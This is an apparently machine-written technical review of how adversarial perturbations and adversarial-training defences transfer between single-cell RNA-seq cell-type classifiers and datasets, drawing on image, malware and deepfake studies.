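# Transferability of adversarial attacks and defences across single-cell datasets and cell-type classifiers

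## Automated cell annotation and what it means for an attack to transfer

Cell annotation gives each cell in a single-cell dataset a cell-type label, such as "B cell" or "monocyte". Software can do this by comparing the genes active in a new cell with those active in cells of known type. An adversarial attack on such software is a deliberate, often small, change to the data that produces a wrong label. The attack transfers if a change developed on one classifier or dataset also causes errors on another. A defence transfers if it also protects a classifier or dataset other than the one it was developed on.

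### One cell's route to a label

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells through the messenger RNA (mRNA) that active genes produce. *An overview of computational methods in single-cell transcriptomic cell type annotation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a laboratory extracts each cell's mRNA, copies it into DNA and sequences the copies. Counting each gene's copies gives a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. A large share of the entries are zero, partly because cells leave many genes silent and partly because the chemistry captures only some of the mRNA. Droplet machines from 10x Genomics handle many cells but detect fewer genes in each than the Smart-seq method does. Such technical differences between datasets are called batch effects.

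PBMC3k is a public dataset of about 2,700 blood cells from a healthy donor. Suppose the sequencer counted 2,000 mRNA molecules in one of its B cells, four of them from the gene *MS4A1*. *Annotation of cell types (ACT)* (Quan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lists *MS4A1* among the four most used markers of B cells in human blood.

The cell first has to pass a quality filter. In *adverSCarial*, a software package for attacking cell classifiers, Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) kept PBMC3k cells with between 200 and 2,500 detected genes and at most 5% of their expression from mitochondrial genes, since a high mitochondrial share often indicates a damaged cell. They allowed a mitochondrial share of up to 20% for fetal kidney and 50% for two sets of tumour biopsies.

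The next step is normalisation, which makes cells with different total counts comparable. In *CohortHijack*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) scale every cell to 10,000 counts, add 1 to each value and take the natural logarithm. The four *MS4A1* molecules become 20 after scaling, and the logarithm of 21 is about 3.04. Their pipeline then keeps up to 1,500 highly variable genes, puts them on a common scale and compresses them into 40 principal components, which are weighted sums of genes that capture most of the variation.

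A classifier turns these numbers into a cell-type label. It learns from a reference dataset, whose cells are already labelled, and then labels the new cells in a query dataset. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, each cell type has a weight for every input. For each type, the classifier multiplies the inputs by their weights and adds up the products. It then converts the sums into probabilities and picks the most probable type.

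Some tools use a majority vote among similar cells to set the final labels. CellTypist, a widely used logistic-regression tool, can label each cell independently, split the dataset into many small clusters of similar cells and then give every cell the most common label in its cluster. If 24 cells in a cluster of 30 are first labelled as B cells, CellTypist relabels the other six as B cells too. A cell's final label therefore depends on which other cells are in the dataset. An attack that changes one cell's initial label may have no effect on its final label, whereas an attack on the whole cluster may succeed.

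### The families of annotation tool

*Computational modelling of cell identity* (Shim, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 methods and is the source of most of the examples below. The neural-network example, scTab, comes from the review *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*, and the language-model example comes from *SCSEQ*, which presents a web tool for single-cell analysis.

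| Family | Example | How it reaches a label |
|---|---|---|
| Marker lists | scType | Scores each cluster of cells against curated lists of marker genes |
| Reference matching | SingleR | Finds the labelled reference cells whose expression correlates best with the query cell |
| Support vector machine | scPred | Draws boundaries between cell types in a space of principal components |
| Random forest | SingleCellNet | Combines many decision trees, which ask whether gene A is more active than gene B |
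| Neural network | scTab | Passes expression values through layers of learned weights, trained on over 22 million cells |
| Single-cell foundation model | Geneformer | Ranks a cell's genes by relative expression and applies a network pretrained on 30 million cells |
| General language model | Qwen-Max, within SCSEQ | Receives the tissue name and the top ten marker genes of a cluster as text |

Single-cell foundation models are pretrained on millions of cells, which teaches them to turn a cell into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cells close together. *Single-cell foundation models*, a review, describes how a classifier then assigns a cell type from the embedding, and how a laboratory can fine-tune the whole model on a small set of its own labelled cells. The models take in gene expression in different forms. Geneformer uses ranks, scGPT sorts values into bins, and scFoundation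 uses the continuous values. A slight increase in one gene's expression might therefore change the input to scFoundation but not the input to Geneformer.

Many such tools exist, but how many laboratories rely on them is less clear. Quan and colleagues reviewed more than 5,200 publications on human and mouse data from January 2020 to September 2022 and found that about 90% assigned labels by hand, although automatic annotation was growing. A more recent review, *Harnessing single-cell omics for farmed animal improvement and human health*, still calls manual comparison with marker genes the most common strategy. Automatic tools appear more established in large atlas projects, and *Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP)* lists Azimuth, CellTypist and popV as commonly used. The choice also depends on the tissue. *Sketching T cell atlases in the single‐cell era* recommends automatic annotation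 for well-known tissues such as blood and clustering for poorly characterised ones. An attack could also affect manual annotation, since the expert works from the same expression table, but an expert may notice an odd gene that a classifier misses.

### Evasion attacks, backdoors and access to the model

An adversarial perturbation here is a deliberate change to the expression values of one or more genes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the data given to a classifier that has already been trained. For cell annotation, that could mean raising the expression values of a few genes in a query file so that the classifier labels B cells as monocytes.

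An attacker creates a backdoor during training, for instance by adding cells that have an unusual pattern in a few genes and the label "T cell". The finished model labels ordinary cells correctly, but it labels any cell with this trigger pattern a T cell. The attacker therefore needs to influence both the training and the cells that the model later classifies.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model, but may be able to submit cells and see the labels or scores it returns. Many real attackers fall in between, such as one who knows which tool a laboratory uses but not the reference data it relies on.

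### Two standard ways to compute a perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images. Applied to a cell, it reads:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the cell's expression values, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the classifier's parameters. $J$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each gene's value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, plus or minus one, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The result, $x_{adv}$, is a cell in which every gene with a non-zero gradient has moved by $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the correct label less likely.

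Small changes to each input are enough to fool a classifier because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 2,000 genes, an average weight of 0.02 and a step of 0.1, a typical gene moves the score by only 0.002, but all the genes together move it by 4. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

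Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The cell after $t$ steps is $x^{(t)}$, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. If a gene's value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, the projection, $\operatorname{Proj}_{x,\epsilon}$, moves it back to that limit. Fievet and colleagues use $\epsilon$ for both the step size and the limit. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can find errors that a single straight step misses.

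Both methods need the gradient, so they require white-box access to a model that has one. Random forests and tools that count markers have no gradient. An attacker can instead alter a gene's expression value slightly, rerun the classifier and see how the scores change. Fievet and colleagues base one of their attacks on this idea.

### Why "imperceptible" is hard to define for a cell

The size limit has a natural meaning for images. Many digital images store each pixel in 8 bits, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range. People can also look at the altered picture and confirm that it still shows a panda or a stop sign.

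People do not recognise cells by looking at thousands of expression values, and a limit on changes to those values means little without knowing how they were processed. A change of 0.1 has a different meaning in raw counts than after scaling or taking logarithms, and it may not correspond to a possible measurement. In the B cell above, which has 2,000 counts, a single molecule becomes 5 after scaling to 10,000 counts and about 1.79 after the logarithm, so no gene can have a value of 0.1 after this processing. An FGSM perturbation that changed hundreds of zeros to 0.1 would be tiny by the usual mathematical measure, but anyone who checked for impossible values would easily detect it. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in network security, where attacks designed for continuous data produce examples that could not occur in real traffic.

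Changes to the data are also easier to see in some plots than in others. Fievet and colleagues altered one gene, *ICAM1*, in a cluster of B cells and found that the usual two-dimensional map of the dataset had a similar layout afterwards. A heatmap of only the 100 most discriminating genes made such changes easier to spot.

Altering expression data can also make it unclear which label a classifier should give. A picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda after its pixels change, and a cell's type likewise stays the same when someone edits its expression table. But that table is often the only evidence of the cell's type. If an attacker switches off every B-cell marker in the file and switches on the T-cell markers, "T cell" is the correct label for the altered data. This is data forgery, and it would deceive a human expert too. A perturbation exposes a fault in the classifier only if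 enough evidence for the original type remains, and there is no agreed threshold for how much is enough.

### Three ways of carrying an attack over

Papers may report that an attack "works across" several classifiers or datasets, and the phrase can cover three quite different experiments.

A perturbed cell transfers if it was made to fool one classifier and also fools another. For example, a researcher might run PGD against a neural network until the network labels a B cell as a monocyte, then give the same perturbed cell to CellTypist. The neural network is the source classifier and CellTypist is the target classifier. The transfer rate is the share of perturbed cells fooling the source that also fool the target. The test is only meaningful if CellTypist labels the unperturbed cell correctly. The result also depends on whether the researcher perturbed raw counts or processed values, since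 the target may normalise the data differently or discard the perturbed genes.

An attacker can also transfer the perturbation itself, by working out a set of gene changes once and applying it to new cells or a new dataset. Fievet and colleagues found that raising *ICAM1* to its 99th percentile throughout a cluster of naive B cells made scType label the cluster as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. To test transfer, one would make the same change to B cells from a second donor and run scType again with nothing else altered. The 99th percentile may be a different number in the second donor, so the experimenter has to choose between using that donor's 99th percentile and reusing the first donor's value. Changing the classifier at the same time would make a success more impressive, but a failure would be much harder to explain because either change could have caused it.

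A repeated attack, by contrast, reuses only the method. Fievet and colleagues searched each of five classifiers separately for single genes that could be changed to mislead it. Their examples include *ICAM1* for scType, *RPS27* for scAnnotatR, *ACTB* for CHETAH and *CAMKK2* for their own neural network. These results are good evidence of a shared weakness, but they do not show whether the *ICAM1* change would also mislead scAnnotatR. The difference matters in practice because a repeated attack requires some access to every new target, while a transferable perturbation can be prepared elsewhere.

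### When a defence transfers

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on perturbed examples with their correct labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues replace the training inputs with the highest-loss perturbed versions they can find within a chosen limit on perturbation size, and update the model on those. This does not directly address larger perturbations or other kinds of perturbation.

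In early image experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on new FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on the original network misled the defended one 19.6% of the time, and examples made on the defended network misled the original 40.9% of the time. The defended network therefore resisted examples made on either network about equally well. But all the images came from the same dataset and every attack used FGSM, so whether the protection extends to other datasets or other attacks are separate questions. Vassilev and colleagues warn that many published defences seemed to work against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

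A defence for cell annotation could transfer in at least three senses. The defended classifier could resist a kind of attack that was absent from its training. It could stay resistant on query cells from another laboratory, which have their own batch effects. Or the perturbed cells made for one classifier could protect a second classifier that trains on them. If repeating the whole procedure from scratch on the second classifier also worked, that would show that the procedure is useful, but not that any protection had transferred from the first.

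Fievet and colleagues recommend filtering out aberrant values before classification, and a laboratory can put such a filter in front of any tool. However, the filter's limits are hard to set and may need to change with the tissue and the instrument. A perturbation that keeps every gene within its normal range would pass through.

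## Why a perturbation works on a second classifier or fails to

A perturbed cell fools a second classifier if the changes that lowered the first classifier's score for the correct cell type also lower the second's enough to change its label. This depends on how similarly the two classifiers weight the genes and how confident the second was before the perturbation. Most of the evidence comes from work on images and malware, so applying it to gene expression takes some inference.

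### A linear example

Suppose two linear classifiers use four genes to decide whether a cell is a B cell or a monocyte. Each computes a margin, which is a weighted sum of the expression values plus a constant. A positive margin means "B cell" and a negative one means "monocyte". The attacker knows only one of the classifiers, the source, and may change each expression value by at most 0.5. A sign attack such as FGSM changes every value by the full 0.5 in the direction that lowers the source classifier's margin.

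| Gene | Source weight | Target weight | Change | Effect on source margin | Effect on target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −2.25 | −0.5 |

The attack made on the source lowers the target's margin by 0.5, a third of the 1.5 that the best attack on the target would achieve. The change to gene 4 has no effect on the target's margin, and the change to gene 3 raises it because that gene counts towards the B cell label in one classifier and against it in the other. For a B cell with a source margin of 2 and a target margin of 0.4, the attack would fool both classifiers. If the target margin were 1, it would fool only the source, although an attack made on the target would have succeeded.

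Now suppose the target's gene selection drops gene 1 and its other weights stay the same. The perturbation loses the effect that helped the attack most, so it raises the target margin by 0.25 and makes the target more confident in the correct label.

### Aligned gradients and simple source models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended this reasoning to classifiers that are not linear. For a small perturbation, the gradient of the loss plays the part of the weights. If the attacker may move the input by a total distance of $\epsilon$, the target's loss rises by approximately

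$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \,\lVert \nabla \ell_{target} \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the source's gradient and the target's. A large target gradient means that small changes have large effects on the target, whoever computes them. The cosine is the share of the best possible effect that the borrowed perturbation achieves. In the example above it is 0.64, and it falls to zero when the target drops gene 1. (The sign attack did worse in both cases because it limits the change to each gene and not the total distance.)

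Transfer also depends on the source model's complexity. A very flexible model can have an irregular loss that changes when the model is retrained on a new sample, and an attack may exploit irregularities that the target does not share. Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten eights and nines, training source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images. Simpler, more strongly regularised source models gave perturbations that transferred better on average. Sources trained on only a fifth of the data did about as well. If this holds for cells, a logistic regression trained on a modest public dataset might be a better starting point for an attacker than a copy of a laboratory's neural network.

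### Overlapping weak regions and shared fragile features

Two other early explanations concern what the classifiers have in common. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the independent directions of change that would fool a network on the same image. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, they found about 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. With two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the numbers fell to about 15 and 2. They also found that two models' boundaries between classes usually lie closer to each other than to the images. A perturbation that goes well past the source's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's too.

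Two classifiers can both be easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding a pattern to images of threes and sevens, in which two central pixels had the same sign in a seven and opposite signs in a three. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model came to rely on it. Both models could still be fooled, but adversarial examples made for one did not fool the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred on the original images. Something similar could happen between logistic regression, which adds up the effects of single genes, and SingleCellNet, which compares genes in pairs.

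Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns from the data, some of which predict the label well but are easy to reverse with small changes. To test this, they perturbed photographs so that a network assigned each one to a wrong class, and then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. A network trained on it still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes. They then trained five network designs on such data. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

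### What newer experiments support

These explanations are seven to nine years old, and recent work supports parts of each. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got 33.4%. They then tested whether every perturbation relies on such shared patterns. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the four networks' combined output. With a limit of 3/255 per pixel, 39.6% of the perturbations changed it by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes, compared with 0.2% at a limit of 8/255.

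Small perturbations often exploit a weakness specific to one trained model, while larger ones mostly use patterns that other models have also learned. This is a problem for anyone attacking cell annotation, because the least noticeable perturbation may also be the least likely to transfer.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a more detailed mechanism. Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and a perturbation can exploit the overlaps. Transfer depended on whether two networks had arranged their features similarly. Transfer averaged 98% when all features in the data were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. Gene expression levels are often correlated, which might lead different cell-type classifiers to arrange their features similarly,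 but this is a guess based on artificial data.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) report the most controlled comparison in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then tried two attacks on every pair of source and target detectors. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, and CW-EOT looks for perturbations that survive small rotations, shifts and noise. The table gives the rise in attack success, in percentage points, when source and target share one characteristic, after accounting for the others.

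| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family of network | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All four kinds of similarity helped attacks transfer, but their ranking depended on the attack, so there is no single answer to how similar two classifiers are. The effect of pretraining is the most relevant for single-cell foundation models, because classifiers that two laboratories fine-tune from the same public model may inherit some of the same weaknesses, even if the laboratories use different cells.

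Mamede and colleagues also show that average transfer rates can understate how vulnerable a classifier is. A typical source fooled a typical target on only 7.21% of images with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. But on average, 64.48% of images were vulnerable to at least one perturbation from a pool of sources, even after leaving out sources with the target's network design or its full training data. This is an upper limit, since a real attacker would need to find out which perturbation works. Still, one failed transfer test is weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

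Adversarial training may also change transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between ordinary image classifiers but stronger transfer among adversarially trained ones, even when their designs differ. This is probably because the training leaves them sensitive to the same parts of the image. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained sources produce perturbations that work on a wide range of targets. *RobustBlack* (2024), however, finds that robust sources do worse against ordinary targets. The benefit of a robust source therefore seems to depend on the target.

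Transfer also depends on where the attacker makes the change. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), perturbations of input images transferred between classifiers, but perturbations of a network's internal representations transferred little or not at all. This suggests that attacks on cell-type classifiers are more likely to transfer if they change the gene expression file than if they change a foundation model's embeddings.

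### Transfer varies from one starting point to the next

Classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights can respond differently to the same perturbed input. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 such networks on the same images of handwritten digits. They used one network to make 100 perturbed versions of each of 1,000 images and tested them on the other 100 networks. The average perturbed image fooled only 8% of them. Success depended heavily on the original image. The percentage of networks fooled had a standard deviation of 18 points across all perturbed images, but about 2 points among versions of the same image. In a similar experiment with colour photographs, the average was 36%.

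Katzir and Elovici also compared two source networks that differed only in their starting weights. Among perturbations that fooled at least one target from at least one source, the two sources gave the same result for only 27%. They conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular perturbed input will work, and that the danger from transfer is therefore much smaller than people believe.

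That conclusion seems too strong for cell annotation. Their attack produces images that lie just past the source model's boundary, where a slight difference between the models can undo it. Demontis and colleagues go further past the boundary because such attacks transfer better. The attacker's aim also matters. Someone trying to get past a face scanner has one attempt, whereas someone altering a file of 10,000 cells may be satisfied if 1,000 get the wrong label.

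The perturbed digits fooled random forests 74% of the time on average, far more often than they fooled the neural networks, and success on one type of model correlated only weakly with success on the other (0.24). Demontis and colleagues had found a possible reason in their own forests. One tree separated eights from nines by testing whether a pixel was above 0.002, and raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change its prediction. An attack that slightly changes nearly every input is likely to cross many such thresholds.

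### Shared training data and shared classes

An attacker often does not know which data or classes the target learned from. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied how much of each the attacker's and target's classifiers shared, while keeping the amount of training data constant. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, attack success was higher when the classifiers shared more training images (correlation 0.81) but slightly lower when they shared more classes (−0.31). On the similar ten-class CIFAR-10, both correlations had the opposite sign (−0.43 for shared images and 0.66 for shared classes). On the larger datasets, results also varied more between runs when the classifiers had few classes in common. The researchers had no explanation for the pattern.

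Success became more predictable when each step of the attack hid a random selection of the source's classes, repeated this many times and averaged the resulting changes. This kept the perturbation from depending on any one class that the target might lack. Success was then almost independent of the number of shared classes and rose steadily with the amount of shared data.

### Obstacles particular to expression data

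Each processing step before classification can weaken or redirect a perturbation. The effects below are inferences from how those steps work, and any supporting experiments used images or malware rather than cells.

Two tools may keep different sets of highly variable genes, and changing a gene that the target discards has no effect. Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which two models use entirely separate inputs. A perturbation made specifically for one model cannot fool the other, but a perturbation made on a third model that uses all the inputs might fool both. An attacker could therefore train the source model on as many genes as possible, or alter only well-known markers that most tools are likely to keep.

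**Scaling.** Many pipelines divide each gene's values by their standard deviation in the dataset. Suppose an attacker raises a gene's value by 1 on the logarithmic scale. If the gene's standard deviation is 0.5 in the source's dataset and 2 in the target's, the source's input rises by 2 but the target's rises by only 0.5.

Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, found a similar problem with images. A PGD limit of 8 is modest for networks whose pixel values span 255 units, but one network used values from −1 to 1, and the same limit turned its images into noise. The noise fooled both other networks every time. Scaling the limit to that network's range cut the transfer rates to 19% and 14%.

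Geneformer's input is a ranking of genes by relative value. If a gene has a value of 2.0 and its neighbours in the ranking have 1.5 and 2.6, raising it by 0.5 leaves the input unchanged, while raising it by 0.7 moves the gene up one place. Where many genes have almost equal values, a tiny change can move a gene past dozens of others. A perturbation could therefore greatly affect Geneformer's output but barely affect that of logistic regression, or the reverse.

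**Batch effects.** A different protocol changes the cell's starting point. In the linear example, the perturbation lowers the target margin by 0.5, which is enough for a B cell with a margin of 0.4. If a second laboratory's protocol gives similar cells a margin of 0.9, the same perturbation fails. Batch-correction software might also remove part of a perturbation, particularly one applied to every cell in a file, because it would look like a technical difference. The nearest evidence is again from deepfake detection. Mamede and colleagues report that Serrano, Umlil and Thomas found that attacks still worked when both the model and the dataset changed, but the benefits of adversarial training became less reliable across datasets.

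A count cannot go below zero, so sparsity limits which genes an attacker can lower. This can help transfer as well as hinder it. Suppose genes 3 and 4 are already at zero in the example cell. The attacker can then change only genes 1 and 2, and the source margin falls by 1.5 instead of 2.25. But the target margin falls by 1 instead of 0.5, because the change to gene 3 would have raised it.

Malware data are a partial test because a typical Android app has only a few of the many features a detector checks for. Demontis and colleagues let attackers add features but not remove them, and attacks built on simpler models again transferred better. Random forests were much harder to fool than with digits, because changing a few features rarely affects every tree.

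One reference dataset may label CD4 and CD8 T cells separately while another labels both "T cell". If a perturbation changes the first classifier's prediction from CD4 to CD8, the same error cannot appear on a classifier trained on the second dataset. Researchers have to map both label sets to a common one before counting successful attacks. The experiments by Richards and colleagues are the closest test of mismatched classes, but their results changed direction between image datasets, so they don't clearly predict what would happen with cells.

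### Measuring transfer against chance

Tramèr and colleagues calculate transfer rates using only inputs that both classifiers originally got right. Suppose two annotation tools correctly label the same 900 cells, and the attack fools the source on 720 of them. If 180 of those 720 perturbed cells also fool the target, the transfer rate is 180/720, or 25%.

Mamede and colleagues instead divide by the number of inputs that the target originally labelled correctly, whether or not the attack fooled the source. If no other perturbed cells fooled the target, that method would give 180/900, or 20%, for the same experiment. The difference was negligible in their study because the attacks fooled the source more than 99% of the time on average, but it could be large for a weaker attack.

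The 25% transfer rate also needs a baseline, because some cells lie so close to a boundary that almost any change would alter their label. Lindqvist's noise images are an extreme case, since their perfect transfer rate was not evidence of a shared weakness. To get a baseline, the researcher applies random changes of equal size to the same 720 cells. If these fool the target on 45 cells, the baseline is 6.25%. The attack is then four times as effective as random changes, and about 19 percentage points of the transfer rate come from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size.

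The random changes should resemble the attack in every other way. If the attack moves 50 genes by 0.5 each, the random version should change 50 genes with similar expression levels by the same amount and enter the pipeline at the same step. Otherwise the comparison might only show that the target is more sensitive to some genes than to others.

Attacking the target classifier directly also helps explain why the perturbation transfers on only 180 of the 720 cells. If a direct attack of the same size fools the target on 700 cells, the target is vulnerable, but the perturbation made for the other classifier suits it poorly. If the direct attack succeeds on only 200, the target is hard to fool, and 180 transfers is close to the most an attacker could expect.

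With 720 independent cells, the margin of error on a 25% transfer rate is about three percentage points. But cells from the same donor and cluster are not independent, and Katzir and Elovici found that success depends strongly on the starting point. Testing 100 perturbations of one B cell, or 720 similar B cells from one donor, would therefore give a much less reliable estimate than testing the same number of independent cells. A better test would use several donors and cell types and report the transfer rate for each.

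## Adversarial training for cell-type classifiers and how far its protection reaches

Adversarial training can make a cell-type classifier much harder to fool with the kind of perturbation it trained on. The main single-cell evidence is *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (2023), in which Sadria, Layton and Bader trained and attacked a separate classifier on each of several datasets. Their results therefore do not show whether adversarial training on one dataset protects a classifier on another. The closest evidence on that question comes from images.

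Single-cell researchers also use the term "adversarial training" for a way of removing batch effects. In *LeCellModel* (2026), one network turns cells into embeddings, and a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict each cell's batch from its embedding. The first network is trained to make those predictions fail. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Adversarial Training of Single-Cell RNA-seq* describes a project that uses such an adversary to measure how well batch effects have been corrected. If the adversary can still identify the batches after correction, some batch effect remains. Neither method is designed to protect a classifier from an attacker.

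Virtual adversarial training is closer to a defence. It perturbs each training cell in the direction that most changes the classifier's own prediction, and penalises that change in prediction. *Adversarial dense graph convolutional networks for single-cell classification* uses it to make a classifier named HNNVAT more robust, but the advantage it reports over earlier methods is in ordinary accuracy on benchmark datasets.

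### Retraining on perturbed cells

Sadria and colleagues began with simulated data, where the correct label of every cell is known. The program SERGIO simulated gene regulation to produce data for 1,200 genes in 2,700 cells of nine types. A multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, classified these cells with 98.2% accuracy.

The researchers then used the trained network's gradients to make perturbed copies of the 2,700 cells with FGSM and PGD. They added the copies, with their correct labels, to the original cells and retrained the network on all 5,400. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell as low as 30%, while the retrained network's accuracy was almost 100%.

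They also tested whether rare cell types would benefit. They removed 75–85% of the cells from three of the nine types, which would leave 45 to 75 cells in a type that started with 300. Retraining again made the network more robust for every type, including the three reduced ones.

### What the choice of perturbation size assumes

Expression data has no standard value of $\epsilon$, so Sadria and colleagues looked for one that noticeably lowered the classifier's accuracy without disrupting the structure of the data. They judged the structure by eye on a UMAP plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar cells near each other. FGSM perturbations with $\epsilon$ between 1 and 1.2 met both conditions. At an $\epsilon$ of 3.2, the map lost its overall structure.

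These sizes refer to processed values, since the researchers log-normalised, centred and scaled the data. If they scaled each gene to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an $\epsilon$ of 1.2 moves every gene by 1.2 standard deviations. Over 1,200 genes, that is a straight-line distance of $1.2\sqrt{1200}$, or about 42, while a typical cell is only about 35 ($\sqrt{1200}$) from the dataset average. The perturbation is therefore very large, and checking individual expression values would probably reveal it even though the map looks normal.

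The map can look normal because FGSM may push cells of the same type in similar directions, which keeps them grouped even if the expression of the genes that identified them has changed. Nine distinct groups on a map are therefore weak evidence that each group's original label is still correct.

The choice of $\epsilon$ also depends on the classifier, because another network might lose accuracy at a much smaller value. Sadria and colleagues note that the best value varies with the data and the task. Other laboratories therefore could not adopt an $\epsilon$ of 1.2 as a limit for their own tissue.

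### Is the retrained network hard to attack?

A recovery from 30% to almost 100% is unusually complete. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early image experiments, the defended network still misclassified 17.9% of the perturbed images.

Simulated data might be easier to defend. If two cells of different types differ by less than $2\epsilon$ in every gene, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and no classifier can then label both correctly. With an $\epsilon$ of 1.2, at least one gene must therefore differ by more than 2.4 standard deviations. If the nine types are equally common and a gene is either fully on or fully off in each, a gene that is on in just one type differs by about 3.2 standard deviations between that type and the rest. For a gene that is on in three types, the difference is only about 2.1, which is too small. Simulated cells may have enough genes that cleanly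 mark a single type. Such markers are probably rarer in real data, where many zeros come from mRNA that the chemistry missed.

The result could also depend on how the researchers tested the retrained network. Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training computes new perturbations throughout training, as the network changes. Sadria and colleagues instead describe generating perturbed cells from the trained network and then retraining on them. Their article does not specify whether they computed new perturbations on the retrained network for the final test. If they reused perturbations made on the original network, the test measured how well those transfer to the retrained one, and a direct attack might fool it far more often.

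A made-up example with a single gene shows how large the gap can be. Type A cells have a value of 0.5, type B cells have −0.5, and the original classifier has its boundary at 0. A perturbation of 1.2 moves the A cells to −0.7 and the B cells to 0.7. A flexible network retrained on all four groups can add boundaries at −0.6 and 0.6 and label every group correctly, so it scores 100% on the stored perturbations. But an attacker can fool the retrained network with a new perturbation of only 0.15, which moves an A cell from 0.5 to 0.65. Fooling the original network took a change of more than 0.5, so retraining made the classifier easier to attack in this example.

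A related problem is that some test cells may have had near-copies in the training set. Sadria and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, but they made 2,700 perturbed cells, as many as there were cells in the whole dataset. If a cell and its perturbed copy were on opposite sides of the split, the test was too easy. A safer procedure is to set the test cells aside first and attack them only after retraining. The code is public, so another group could run this check with little effort.

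### Four real tissues

Sadria and colleagues next used 18,231 cells of 14 types from the developing mouse hippocampus. Their network labelled most types well, although it confused mature and immature granule neurons. PGD significantly lowered its accuracy, and adversarial training with FGSM and PGD made it significantly more robust. They repeated the procedure on 2,531 cells of seven types from the embryonic mouse pancreas, and adversarial training helped again.

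They then attacked two published classification methods. Because SingleCellNet's random forest has no gradient, they replaced it with a support vector machine. They trained this version on a mouse lung reference dataset of 2,500 cells, sampling 200 cells per type, and used it to label cells from an independent mouse lung dataset. The attack greatly reduced precision (the share of cells given a label that are of that type) and recall (the share of cells of a type that are labelled correctly).

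The result applies to the modified tool and does not show whether the original SingleCellNet is vulnerable. The experiment had already produced the perturbed lung cells needed for a transfer test. Running the original random forest on them would have shown whether perturbations made on a support vector machine also fool a forest trained on the same reference.

The other method was a multilayer perceptron for human brain data from the Allen Brain Map, which contained 15,603 cells of 45 inhibitory neuron types, 24 excitatory neuron types and 6 non-neuronal types. FGSM sharply reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for all 75 types. Because the categories are so fine, some of the errors may be confusions between closely related neurons. The F1 score counts these the same as mistaking a neuron for an immune cell, though they would matter less to many laboratories.

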